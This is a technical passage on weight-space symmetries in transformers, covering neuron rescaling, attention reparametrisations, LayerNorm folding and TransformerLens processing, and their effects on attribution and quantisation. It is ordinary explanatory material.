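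The second condition matters for credit because two heads with the same query–key product have identical attention weights, so the output depends only on the sum of their value–output products. One could move any part of a value–output product from one head to the other, so the split of credit between the two heads would be arbitrary, although the block's total would be fixed. The theorem covers an isolated attention module with arbitrary inputs and no rotary position encoding. Inside a network, the module receives only normalised vectors, so the theorem does not rule out further equivalences there.

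### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and z. Multiplying both numbers by a positive c multiplies the larger one by c, so

ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for c > 0.

It follows that one can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by c, and divide its output weights by c:

(a/c) ReLU(cw · z + cb) = (a/c) · c ReLU(w · z + b) = a ReLU(w · z + b).

The bias has to scale too, or the neuron would switch on at a different point. A negative c fails because ReLU(−1) is 0, not −1.

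Suppose a neuron has input weights (3, 4), no bias and output weights (0, 1). Its input is (1, 1), and the margin rises by 0.1 for each unit the block adds to the second coordinate of the stream. The table shows the effect of rescaling with c = 2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | (3, 4) | (6, 8) |
| Norm of input weights | 5 | 10 |
| Output weights | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| Norm of output weights | 1 | 0.5 |
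| Activation | 7 | 14 |
| Neuron's part of the write | (0, 7) | (0, 7) |
| Gradient of the margin, input weights | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.05) |
| Gradient of the margin, output weights | (0, 0.7) | (0, 1.4) |
| Weight times gradient, summed over input weights | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight times gradient, summed over output weights | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When a rescaling multiplies a weight by some factor, it divides that weight's gradient by the same factor. For example, if it doubles a neuron's input weights and halves its output weights, a small change to an input weight has half as much effect as before. The product of each weight and its gradient therefore stays the same, which is one case of a general law derived in a later section.

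Any score that uses only one side of the neuron depends on the choice of c. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on pruning, discusses one such score, the variance of a neuron's activation over a dataset. Suppose neuron A has variance 4 and output norm 1, and neuron B has variance 1 and output norm 3. Variance ranks A first. Rescaling B with c = 3 changes its variance to 9 and its output norm to 1, so B now ranks first, although the network computes the same function. The paper proves that independent rescalings can put neurons in any order by variance, as long as none has zero variance. Multiplying the variance by the squared output norm removes the problem, giving 4 for A and 9 for B both before and after the rescaling.

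The product of the weights along a path through the network also stays the same. The example neuron has two paths with non-zero weight, whose products are 3 × 1 = 3 and 4 × 1 = 4 before rescaling, and 6 × 0.5 = 3 and 8 × 0.5 = 4 afterwards. In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) use these products to bound how far apart the outputs of two ReLU networks can be. They note that bounds based on ordinary distances between weights can be arbitrarily loose, because rescaling can move the weights of two copies of the same network arbitrarily far apart. Rescaling also affects magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. With a threshold of 0.75, pruning would keep the example neuron's output weight before rescaling, when it is 1, and delete it afterwards, when it is 0.5. Gonon and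 colleagues' framework covers skip connections but not attention.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves that the only changes of coordinates that give the same result whether applied before or after a ReLU are permutations combined with positive rescalings. A 90-degree rotation, for example, takes (1, −1) to (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, but applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which rotates to (0, 1). There is therefore more reason to treat individual ReLU neurons as real units of the computation than to treat individual coordinates of the residual stream that way, though the scale of each neuron's activation is still arbitrary.

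### Where rescaling fails, and how gated MLPs restore it

Many transformers use smoother activation functions than ReLU, and with these, positive rescaling changes a neuron's contribution. GPT-2 uses GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If a neuron's input is 1, doubling the input and halving the output weights changes its contribution from GELU(1), about 0.841, to GELU(2)/2, about 0.977, which is 16% more. For SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), the same rescaling changes the contribution from 0.731 to 0.881. Kozyra and Bronstein state that, for these functions, σ(cz) = cσ(z) for all z only if c = 1.

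Multiplying a GELU neuron's pre-activation z by c > 0 and dividing its output weights by c changes its contribution from zΦ(z) to zΦ(cz). As c grows, Φ(cz) approaches 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so the neuron approaches a ReLU. As c approaches zero, Φ(cz) approaches one half and the neuron becomes linear. The error is small when z is far from zero, so a few test prompts might not reveal it.

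Gated MLPs, which LLaMA and many later models use, have an exact version. They have two input matrices, W_gate and W_up, and compute

f(z) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate z) ⊙ (W_up z)].

In a gated MLP, each neuron multiplies a gate value, which passes through SiLU, by an "up" value, which passes through no activation function. Multiplying the neuron's row of W_up by c and dividing its column of W_down by c therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged, as long as the gate row stays the same. For example, a gate input of 1 and an up value of 2 give an activation of 0.731 × 2 = 1.46. With c = 2, the activation doubles to 2.92, and the halved output weights cancel the change. Negative values of c also work, so even the sign of a neuron's activation is a convention. Saying that a neuron "fires positively" on some topic means little unless one also gives the direction of its output weights.

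*FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026), a method for running language models in low precision, makes practical use of this freedom. The activations that enter W_down often include outliers. *FPTQuant* learns a scale factor for each neuron and merges the factors into W_up and W_down, so the rescaling adds no computation when the model runs. It then applies a Hadamard transform to the neurons, as *QuaRot* does to the residual stream. The model has to run this transform as an extra operation because, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes, the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the MLP's hidden layer.

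van Breugel and colleagues do not isolate the benefit of the scale factors. They tested them together with the Hadamard transform and a rotation of the residual stream, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with 4-bit weights and activations. The three together lowered perplexity from 60.52 to 12.78, against 10.48 for the model at full precision.

### Changes of coordinates inside an attention head

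Van Nierop's count of redundant parameters included two rewrites of the weights inside each attention head. The first changes the value and output matrices. At position i, a head's output is W_O (α_i1 W_V z_1 + α_i2 W_V z_2 + …), where α_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j. Because this weighted average is linear in the value vectors, replacing W_V by MW_V and W_O by W_O M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the head's output the same at every position.

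The second symmetry acts on the queries and keys. Attention weights depend on the scores (W_Q z_i) · (W_K z_j), and replacing W_K by AW_K and W_Q by (A⁻¹)ᵀW_Q leaves every score unchanged. Any invertible matrix A works unless the model uses rotary position encoding, as LLaMA does. That encoding rotates the queries and keys, so A must commute with the rotations.

A head of width 2 shows why most matrices fail. Let the query be (1, 0), let the key be (0, 1), and suppose the distance between the tokens rotates the key by 90 degrees, to (−1, 0). The score is −1. If we double the first coordinate of every key and halve the first coordinate of every query, the key is still (0, 1) before rotation, but the query becomes (0.5, 0), so the score changes to −0.5. If we instead double both key coordinates and halve both query coordinates, the score stays at −1.

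Rotary encoding splits each head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. The changes that still preserve the function are a rotation and a scale factor for each pair. Reflections fail because they do not commute with rotations, as van Breugel and colleagues note in their appendix, although the theorem in their main text includes them. If several pairs rotate at the same speed, more matrices commute, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows. Tran, Bui and colleagues proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) that, except for a negligible set of special weights, rotary attention has no symmetries beyond these restricted changes, the free choice of M and the reordering of heads. Position encodings that are added to the input do not restrict the symmetries.

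Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further, because heads that share a key head or value head must share its change of coordinates. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives formulas for the number of free query–key parameters. For a block with 32 query heads of width 128, they yield:

| Type of attention | Free query–key parameters per block |
|---|---|
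| Separate key heads, no rotary encoding | 524,288 |
| 8 shared key heads, no rotary encoding | 131,072 |
| Separate key heads, rotary encoding | 4,096 |
| 8 shared key heads, rotary encoding | 1,024 |

Rotary encoding does not act on the values, so with 8 shared value heads the value–output side keeps all 131,072 free parameters. This may explain why *FPTQuant* gains more from the value–output change than from the query–key change. Adding the value–output change to the 4-bit model described above lowered perplexity from 12.78 to 11.84, while adding the query–key change lowered it only to 12.45.

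These restrictions are easy to get wrong. OSTQuant, an earlier method, rescales individual coordinates of queries and keys before the rotary step, which is the error in the width-2 example. Van Breugel and colleagues tested several methods by adding random noise to each method's transform parameters in an unquantised model. An exact rewrite should preserve the output whatever values those parameters take. FPTQuant's perplexity stayed constant, while OSTQuant's got much worse even at moderate noise.

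Exact rewrites of this kind don't change a head's contribution to the output, but they do change the norm of W_V and the length of a value vector, so neither reliably measures how much the head contributes. The product W_O W_V does not change, so it avoids this problem. The same freedom to rewrite the weights complicates comparisons between separately trained models, and Tran, Bui and colleagues object that the alignment method of Theus and colleagues overlooks it.

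### Why a plain feed-forward network is different

In a plain feed-forward network, each weight matrix is usually its own layer, so a neuron's input weights are in one layer and its output weights are in the next. Rescaling the neuron therefore shifts weight norm between layers. If the example neuron is the only one in its layer, the norms of the two layers are 5 and 1. With c = 1/5 they become 1 and 5, which reverses the layers' ranking by weight norm. The first layer's activation also shrinks to a fifth of its size.

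Engineers have used this to prepare image classifiers for 8-bit arithmetic, which often applies a single rounding scale to a whole matrix. Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, give the example of a matrix where one neuron's weights range from −128 to 128 and another's from −0.5 to 0.5. Eight bits cannot cover both, and every weight of the second neuron rounds to zero. Their remedy, cross-layer equalisation, divides neuron i's input weights by a factor s_i and multiplies its output weights by s_i, with

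s_i = √(r_i⁽¹⁾ / r_i⁽²⁾),

where r_i⁽¹⁾ and r_i⁽²⁾ are the ranges of its input and output weights. For the example neuron, the ranges are 8 (from −4 to 4) and 2, so s = 2. The input weights become (1.5, 2) and the output weights become (0, 2), and both ranges are now 4.

*A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) reports that the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, fell from 71.72% at full precision to 0.12% after conversion to 8 bits. With equalisation, the 8-bit version reached 69.91%. A further, approximate step that absorbs large biases into the next layer raised this to 70.92%. A large weight range in one layer was thus enough to ruin the model after rounding, even though the range was an accident of scaling and didn't reflect how much the layer mattered.

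The white paper applies equalisation to MobileNetV2 only within each residual block, because the skip connections prevent scale from being moved out of the block. Suppose we double block 1's write in the toy network, from (6, 0) to (12, 0). Halving block 2's input weights wouldn't compensate, because block 2 reads the sum of the write and the old stream, and only the write has doubled. If we leave block 2 unchanged, the margin falls from 1.31 to 1.16.

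In a transformer, the same barrier confines the shift to a single block, between W_in and W_out or between W_V and W_O. The block's combined weight norm also changes, as it did in the toy network. For the example neuron, it cannot fall below √10 (about 3.16) but can grow without limit. Rescaling each block separately can therefore produce any ranking of blocks by weight norm, provided every block allows rescaling. MLP blocks with GELU don't, so rescaling cannot change their weight norms.

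Scaling the whole stream by one constant changes the writes but not the shares. Like a rotation, this scaling is compatible with the normalisers. In the toy network, doubling the embedding and both blocks' output weights changes block 2's write from (0, 18) to (0, 36) and the final scale from 13 to 26. Block 2's share of the margin is then 36/26, the same as the original 18/13.

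## What changes when normalisation gains, biases and means are folded into adjacent weights?

Rotating the residual stream preserves the network's function only if every gain is 1 and any LayerNorm has been converted to RMSNorm. Folding meets both conditions by multiplying fixed steps of the normaliser into neighbouring weight matrices. It leaves each block's share of a margin unchanged, as long as the calculation tracks where the gain and the mean have gone. A block's share of a single logit can change, because it depends on an arbitrary choice in the unembedding.

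### The four steps of LayerNorm

Ashkboos and colleagues write LayerNorm as a chain of simple operations. In the notation used here,

LN(x) = γ ⊙ Mx / ρ(Mx) + β, with M = I − 11ᵀ/d,

where 1 is the all-ones vector and d is the width of the stream. Multiplying by M subtracts the mean from every coordinate, and ρ(Mx) is then the standard deviation of x. The table follows the vector (5, 1) through a LayerNorm with gain (3, 1) and bias (0, 2).

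| Step | Result | Where the step can go |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean, 3 | (2, −2) | Into the earlier matrices that write to the stream |
| Divide by the standard deviation, 2 | (1, −1) | Nowhere |
| Multiply by the gain | (3, −1) | Into the later matrices that read the result |
| Add the bias | (3, 1) | Into the biases of those readers |

Let n be the vector after the division, and let a reader have weights W and bias b. The reader computes

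W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) n + (b + Wβ),

so the folded reader has W_eff = W diag(γ) and b_eff = b + Wβ. The first formula multiplies column i of W by the gain of coordinate i. For example, a neuron with input weights (2, 5) and bias 1 receives 2·3 + 5·1 + 1 = 12 from the vector in the table. Its folded weights are (6, 5) and its folded bias is 1 + 10 = 11. On the input (1, −1) these give 6 − 5 + 11 = 12 again.

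The same change must be made to every matrix that takes the normaliser's output as input: the query, key and value matrices in an attention block, and W_gate and W_up in a gated MLP. Folding the final normaliser into the unembedding changes that matrix too and adds a bias W_U β. A model that shares one matrix between embedding and unembedding therefore needs two separate matrices after folding, whereas a rotation could leave the matrix shared.

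Some models have no bias to which Wβ can be added. For these models, TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, creates a bias filled with zeros and adds Wβ to it, according to the documentation for its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. The resulting network is equivalent to the original but has a few extra parameters.

Gain folding is one instance of a wider symmetry. The output is unchanged if we multiply one coordinate of both the gain and the bias by any non-zero s and divide the matching column of every reader by s. Folding sets every gain to 1 this way, then moves the rescaled bias into the readers' biases.

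Only the division cannot be folded into adjacent weights. It depends on the current input, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, so no fixed matrix can replace it. Batch normalisation, an older method common in image networks, can be folded completely because it divides by constants saved from training.

### Why the gain cannot move upstream

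It may seem that the gain could go into the earlier writes instead, by scaling each coordinate of the stream before it reaches the normaliser. This fails because a normaliser without a gain always returns a vector with root mean square 1 (taking ε as zero), while the original normaliser returns vectors of varying size. Take RMSNorm with gain (7, 1):

| Stream | Gain after the division | Root mean square | Gain before the division | Root mean square |
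|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 7) | (1.4, 1.4) | 1.40 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (7, 1) | (9.8, 0.2) | 6.93 | (1.41, 0.03) | 1 |

The correction factor is 1.40 for the first stream and 6.93 for the second, so no constant in the weights that read them can correct both. A gain with equal coordinates fails too, because the normaliser cancels any positive factor common to the whole stream. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) states that multiplying the input by a positive scalar doesn't change LayerNorm's output, but that in general LN(Dx) ≠ LN(x) when D scales the coordinates unequally.

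A second obstacle is that all later blocks read the same stream, each through a normaliser with its own gain. Scaling the stream to suit one block would distort the input to the others.

### What folding leaves alone

Folding the gain and bias leaves every residual stream state and every write unchanged. The queries, keys, values and hidden neurons also stay the same, because each reader produces the same output as before. Direct logit attribution gives block k the share (u ⊙ γ) · w_k / ρ, where u is the difference between two rows of W_U. In the folded network, the reading vector is already u ⊙ γ and the remaining gain is 1, so the formula returns the same number. With LayerNorm, the leftover term u · β becomes a difference between two unembedding biases and is still not attributed to any block.

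Folding changes the reader matrices. Suppose W_in has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the gain is (1, 5). The singular values of W_in, the factors by which it stretches perpendicular input directions, are 3 and 1. After folding, the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 5), and the singular values are 5 and 3. The most amplified input direction has changed from the first coordinate to the second. The folded matrix is a better guide to what the block responds to, since it acts on vectors of a standard size.

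The weight norm of W_in also rises, from 3.16 to 5.83. Neuron rescaling could not change the weight norms of a GELU block, but moving a factor between the gain and W_in can change the norm of W_in by any amount. A ranking of blocks by weight norm can therefore change even when the blocks use GELU and the model's function stays the same.

Folding the gain also affects composition scores, which TransformerLens can compute for every pair of attention heads. Elhage and colleagues introduced these scores, which multiply an earlier head's output weights by a later head's input weights and compare the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors. If the gain has not been folded into the later head's input weights, the score leaves it out, even though the model applies it on the path between the two heads.

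Folding also changes the activations recorded just after the normaliser. In the table of LayerNorm's four steps, the full normaliser returns (3, 1) and the folded one returns (1, −1). Anyone describing the sign or size of a coordinate at that point therefore needs to note whether folding has been applied.

### Leaving out the final gain, or counting it twice

The most common way to get a wrong attribution from a correct network is to use u instead of u ⊙ γ. Consider an RMSNorm network with final gain γ = (10, 1) and reading vector u = (1, 1). The embedding is (0, 1), block 1 writes (1, 0) and block 2 writes (0, 6). The final stream is (1, 7), with root mean square 5, and the margin is (10·1 + 1·7)/5 = 3.4.

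| | Gain used once | Gain left out | Gain used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Block 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.0 |
| Block 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 3.4 | 1.6 | 21.4 |

Without the gain, block 2 appears to contribute six times as much as block 1, although block 1 contributes more. The error can also reverse a sign. With gain (1, 3), the raw product of a write of (2, −1) with u is +1, but the correct product is −1. Both mistakes are detectable from the totals here, because only the first column adds up to the margin.

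Loading a folded model and then applying the original final normaliser applies that normaliser's gain and bias twice. A tutorial for Tuned Lens, a package that reads predictions from intermediate layers, avoids this by loading GPT-2 with folding switched off, because the package applies the final normaliser itself.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* advises processing the weights before direct logit attribution because raw weights "produce different (wrong) attributions". This is good advice for code that only multiplies writes by W_U, but the error comes from omitting the gain and the mean subtraction. A calculation that includes both gives the same margin shares on raw and processed weights.

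Even after folding, these shares are not exact causal effects, because the scale is still frozen. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the scale, and compared the change in the correct next token's logit with the head's direct logit attribution to that token. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%.

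They then replaced every standard deviation in the model with a constant, one normaliser at a time, while fine-tuning the model. The gap fell to exactly zero, compared with 58% in a control model that had the same fine-tuning but kept ordinary LayerNorm. The loss on held-out web text was 3.08 for the modified model and 3.01 for the control, so the function changed only slightly. The exact attributions describe the modified model and are evidence about the original only to the extent that the two work alike.

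### A direction that LayerNorm readers cannot see

Since M1 = 0, LayerNorm returns the same vector for x and x + k1, for any number k. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, point out that in a pre-norm transformer the residual stream passes through a LayerNorm before it enters each block and the unembedding. Adding any multiple of the all-ones vector to a block's output therefore does not change the model's output.

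Direct logit attribution goes wrong if it ignores LayerNorm's mean subtraction. Suppose a block writes (1, −1, 0) and the reading vector is (2, 0, 1), with gain 1 and the common factor 1/ρ left out. The block's share is 2. Adding 10 times (1, 1, 1) changes the write to (11, 9, 10) and the raw product to 22 + 10 = 32, but no output changes because LayerNorm subtracts the added constant. Subtracting the reading vector's mean, which is 1, from each of its entries gives (1, −1, 0), whose product with either write is 2.

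| Write | Length of the write | Share with (2, 0, 1) | Share with (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| (11, 9, 10) | 17.38 | 32 | 2 |

Centring the write instead of the reading vector gives the same score, because (Mw) · u = w · (Mu). Any gain has to be folded into the reading vector before centring. With gain (3, 1, 3), the reading vector becomes (6, 0, 3), or (3, −3, 0) after centring, and both writes score 6. Centring before applying the gain gives (3, −1, 0), whose coordinates do not sum to zero, and the writes score 4 and 24. TransformerLens therefore centres its reading weights after folding in the gain.

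The part of a block's write that has no effect downstream can vary from prompt to prompt. Replacing W_out with W_out + 1cᵀ, for any vector c, adds c · h times the all-ones vector to the write, where h holds the activations of the block's hidden neurons. Scaling up c can make this addition arbitrarily large. A varying change in a write counts as moved computation only if something downstream responds to it, and nothing downstream responds to this one.

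RMSNorm has no such freedom. If the final stream is (1, −1, 0), its root mean square is 0.82 and the margin is 2/0.82 = 2.45. Adding 10 to each coordinate raises the root mean square to 10.03 and changes the margin to 32/10.03 = 3.19. The two writes have different effects in this network, and the raw product of 32 is correct. Centring the network's reading vectors or writes would be a mistake. TransformerLens's guidance is to switch off both weight centring and bias folding when folding an RMSNorm.

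### Turning a LayerNorm network into an RMSNorm network

Jiang and colleagues use the invisible direction to convert one kind of network into the other. After folding the gains and biases, the conversion has three parts:

1. Subtract the mean from every starting vector, x_0 → Mx_0.
2. Replace the output weights and output bias of every block by MW_out and Mb_out, which subtracts the mean from each column and from the bias. Attention output matrices take the same change.
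3. Replace every LayerNorm by RMSNorm.

The first two parts keep the mean of the stream at zero throughout, since a sum of zero-mean vectors has zero mean. The standard deviation of such a vector equals its root mean square, so the third part changes nothing. This holds with ε as well, because both normalisers add it to the same number.

Suppose the embedding is (4, 0, 2), and a block has one hidden neuron with activation 2 and output weights (3, 6, 0). The write is (6, 12, 0) and the new stream is (10, 12, 2), which LayerNorm centres to (2, 4, −6). In the converted network, the embedding is (2, −2, 0), the output weights are (0, 3, −3) and the write is (0, 6, −6), so the stream is already (2, 4, −6) before LayerNorm. The write's length falls from 13.42 to 8.49, but its correctly computed share is the same because it has lost only its mean, which LayerNorm would have removed before any layer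 read the stream.

The last coordinate of a zero-mean vector is redundant because it equals minus the sum of the others, so a LayerNorm stream of width 768 carries 767 usable numbers. Jiang and colleagues use this in a second version of the network, which stores only d − 1 coordinates per token and reconstructs the last one inside the normaliser.

Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, extend the conversion beyond pre-norm transformers. Their test traces the input of a LayerNorm back through the network. A path succeeds when it reaches a linear layer, because centring that layer's columns gives it a zero-mean output. The search continues back through multiplication by a constant and through every branch of an addition. Most other operations make the conversion fail, such as ReLU, which turns the zero-mean vector (1,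 −1) into (1, 0). Concatenating two branches also fails in their analysis. A pre-norm transformer passes because every path ends at an embedding or a block's output matrix.

They also prove that training can start from the converted form. If the network recomputes the centred weights at every step and backpropagates through the centring, RMSNorm gives the same outputs and gradients as the original LayerNorm. Guo and colleagues report 2–12% faster inference after the conversion, and Jiang and colleagues cut training and inference time by 1–10%. Other methods need the conversion as a first step. Theus and colleagues rely on it to apply a full rotation to GPT-2, and the model-compression code documented by vLLM, a project for running language models, has functions that centre the embeddings and fuse a normaliser's scale into the linear layers after it.

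RMSNorm cannot generally be replaced with LayerNorm, because a network trained with RMSNorm can store information in the mean of its residual stream, which LayerNorm would delete. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) calls this loss irreversible. It also argues, partly on empirical grounds, that LayerNorm's mean subtraction is redundant at inference. This claim is about trained networks, whereas the three-part conversion is exact for any weights.

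### Shifting the unembedding

As in the toy network of the first section, adding the same vector g to every token's row of the unembedding W_U preserves all probabilities, under both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. But it changes each block's share of a single logit, and can even change which block appears to supply most of it.

Suppose the embedding contributes nothing, block 1 writes (1, 0) and block 2 writes (0, 1). The final stream is (1, 1), whose root mean square is 1. Token A's row is (5, 1), token B's row is (4, −1), and we add g = (−3, 3) to both.

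| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A, before | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Token A, after | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Token B, before | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Token B, after | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A minus B, before and after | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Here the larger share of the logit of A moves from block 1 to block 2. The logits do not change on this prompt, since g · (1, 1) = 0, so comparing them would not reveal the shift in shares. On a prompt whose normalised stream is (1.4, 0.2), every logit falls by 3.6. The logit difference between A and B keeps its shares of 1 and 2 throughout, because g cancels in the subtraction.

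Explaining one token's logit requires fixing g by convention. The usual convention is to subtract the average row of W_U from every row. If A and B were the whole vocabulary, the average row would be (4.5, 0) before the shift and (1.5, 3) after it, and the row for A would become (0.5, 1) either way. The shares then describe how far A's logit exceeds the average logit. TransformerLens recommends this because it removes contributions that raise every logit equally, which would otherwise look like support for A.

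The average is still a convention. It weights a token that almost never occurs in text the same as a common word, and adding unused tokens to the vocabulary would change the shares without changing the relative probabilities of the original tokens.

Two operations on W_U are therefore called centring. One subtracts the average row from every row, which fixes g. It changes the logits and doesn't depend on the normaliser. The other subtracts from each row the mean of that row's coordinates, which removes the direction that LayerNorm ignores. This leaves the logits unchanged, but it does depend on the normaliser.

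### How TransformerLens applies these steps

For years, TransformerLens processed models as it loaded them. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the documentation of the older loader, lists four steps that are on by default:

| Setting | What it changes | Logits | A block's write |
|---|---|---|---|
| fold_ln | Moves gains and biases into the readers | Same | Same |
| center_writing_weights | Subtracts the mean from embeddings and output matrices | Same | Loses its all-ones part |
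| center_unembed | Subtracts the average row from W_U | All shift equally | Same |
| fold_value_biases | Moves constants from attention heads to the block's output bias | Same | Same |

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, April 2026) announced that the new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps the raw weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`. The TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. The older loader works throughout version 3 and still processes the weights by default, so two people with the same library version and the same GPT-2 may have different weights. A script that relied on the old defaults and multiplies writes directly by W_U will run on the new loader without an error but omit the final gain.

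The library describes folding as mathematically equivalent, but the compatibility page gives it as the reason that processed logits will not match those of the original model. Apart from rounding, the mismatch comes from centring the unembedding, and it disappears in log-probabilities. The page also says that processing overwrites the weights and that only reloading the model restores them. Reloading is necessary because the product W diag(γ) does not determine its two factors.

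The library also includes tests of the processing. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* first compares the raw bridge with the original model hosted on Hugging Face. It then compares the bridge with the older loader, once without processing and once with it. Two further phases, off by default, use TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing module* to switch on each step alone and then try combinations, to find which one causes a fault.

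These software tests can catch a gain folded into the wrong matrix, but they do not check whether attributions stay the same, and their documentation gives no threshold for passing. Agreement between the two loaders is also limited evidence, because the bridge's processing functions came from the older loader, so both could contain the same mistake.

Rounding can change the output even when the code is correct. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP consists of several smaller networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A tiny numerical difference can make the router pick a different expert, which can change the output much more. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a half-precision test on Mixtral, one such model, in which the absolute errors in the logits, relative to the default model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It suggests two remedies, one of which is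 to skip the weight processing.

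## Where can a constant be moved, and which component then appears to supply it?

Folding a LayerNorm turns its bias into extra biases on the matrices that read its output. Constants like these can often move further, because a bias adds the same vector on every input and another component can supply that vector instead, as long as everything that reads the stream in between can compensate. Moving a constant within a block changes the shares of individual heads and neurons but not the block's share. Moving it between blocks would change the blocks' shares, but a normaliser between them generally prevents this.

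### Value biases inside an attention block

In many models, each head adds a bias b_V to its value vectors. The head's output at position i is then

W_O [α_i1 (W_V z_1 + b_V) + α_i2 (W_V z_2 + b_V) + …] = W_O [α_i1 W_V z_1 + α_i2 W_V z_2 + …] + W_O b_V,

because the attention weights α_i1, α_i2, … sum to one. Wherever the head attends, the bias adds the same vector, W_O b_V. Suppose a head of width 1 attends to two tokens with weights 0.25 and 0.75, their values are 4 and 8, and the bias is 3. The average is 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 11 = 10, which is the 7 it would be without the bias, plus 3.

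TransformerLens sets every value bias to zero and adds the sum of W_O b_V over all heads to the block's output bias. This is exact on every input. Suppose the head above is head 1, a second head has no value bias, and the margin rises by 1 for each unit that either head outputs:

| | Share before folding | Share after folding |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Head 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Output bias | 0 | 3 |
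| Whole block | 18 | 18 |

Head 1 has the larger share before folding and the smaller share afterwards, although the block writes the same vector. The library's documentation justifies the change by noting that it doesn't matter which head a bias is associated with. The folded shares are easier to interpret, since they contain only what each head does with the tokens it attends to. (Zero ablation of head 1 also changes, because deleting the head no longer deletes the constant.)

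A head's constant can always be moved into the output bias, but a constant can be moved into a head only if that head's W_O can produce it. With a head width of 64 and a stream width of 768, the constants that W_O can produce span 64 of the 768 dimensions.

Folding a LayerNorm's bias β into the attention weights can give each head a value bias W_V β, even in a model that originally had no value biases. Folding this value bias into the output bias then adds W_O W_V β.

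The argument fails if the attention weights on real tokens sum to less than one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tests models of this kind. Language models often give much of their attention to the first token, which the paper calls an attention sink. Adding a learned key to each head, with its value fixed at zero, moved the sink from the first token to the new key. In such a model, the contribution of a value bias would depend on the input. If the extra key took 60% of the attention in the example above, the bias of 3 would contribute only 1.2. Folding would then require an extra value of −3 instead of zero, which the architecture doesn't allow. (The paper calls the extra keys "key biases", but they act as additional positions to attend to. They are not the ordinary bias added to every key.)

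### Key and query biases

An ordinary key bias b_K changes the score between positions i and j from q_i · k_j to q_i · k_j + q_i · b_K. The extra term is the same for every j, and adding the same constant to all of a softmax's inputs doesn't change its output, so the attention weights stay the same. The key bias can therefore take any value without changing any head's output. Unlike a value bias, it adds nothing to the residual stream, so changing it requires no compensating change in another component.

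Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, derive this result and test it. They took versions of RoBERTa-large, a language model often used for classification, and replaced one type of attention bias throughout the model with random numbers between −5 and 5:

| Task | Original accuracy | Random key biases | Random query biases | Random value biases |
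|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 96.44% | 96.44% | 70.07% | 49.08% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 90.60% | 90.60% | 41.01% | 31.82% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 92.14% | 92.14% | 64.34% | 36.82% |

Training a small GPT-2 from scratch without key biases also barely changed its test loss, which was 2.9251 with them and 2.9250 without.

Namazifar and colleagues conclude that value biases matter more than query biases. They changed the value biases without adjusting the output biases to compensate, so their experiment shows that the constant matters, but not that it has to come from the value bias. If they had made that adjustment, accuracy would have stayed the same in exact arithmetic.

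Unlike a key bias, a query bias b_Q can't be changed freely, because it adds b_Q · k_j to the score, which differs from token to token and so affects where the head attends. It may still have little effect in a particular head. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one head in GPT-2 Small, omits the query and key biases for simplicity, after finding that including them gave nearly identical results. Only the key bias cancels exactly, so omitting the query bias is an approximation that has to be checked for each head.

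Rotary position encoding stops the key bias from cancelling because it rotates the bias along with the key, so the term the bias adds to the score varies with the key's position j. For example, suppose a query of (1, 0) scores two tokens equally, giving each an attention weight of 0.5, and we add a key bias of (1, 0). Without rotary encoding, both scores rise by 1 and the weights stay at 0.5. If the encoding leaves the first key in place and rotates the second by 90 degrees, the first score rises by 1, the second doesn't change, and the weights become 0.73 and 0.27. In models that rotate only some of each head's coordinates, the bias on the unrotated coordinates still cancels.

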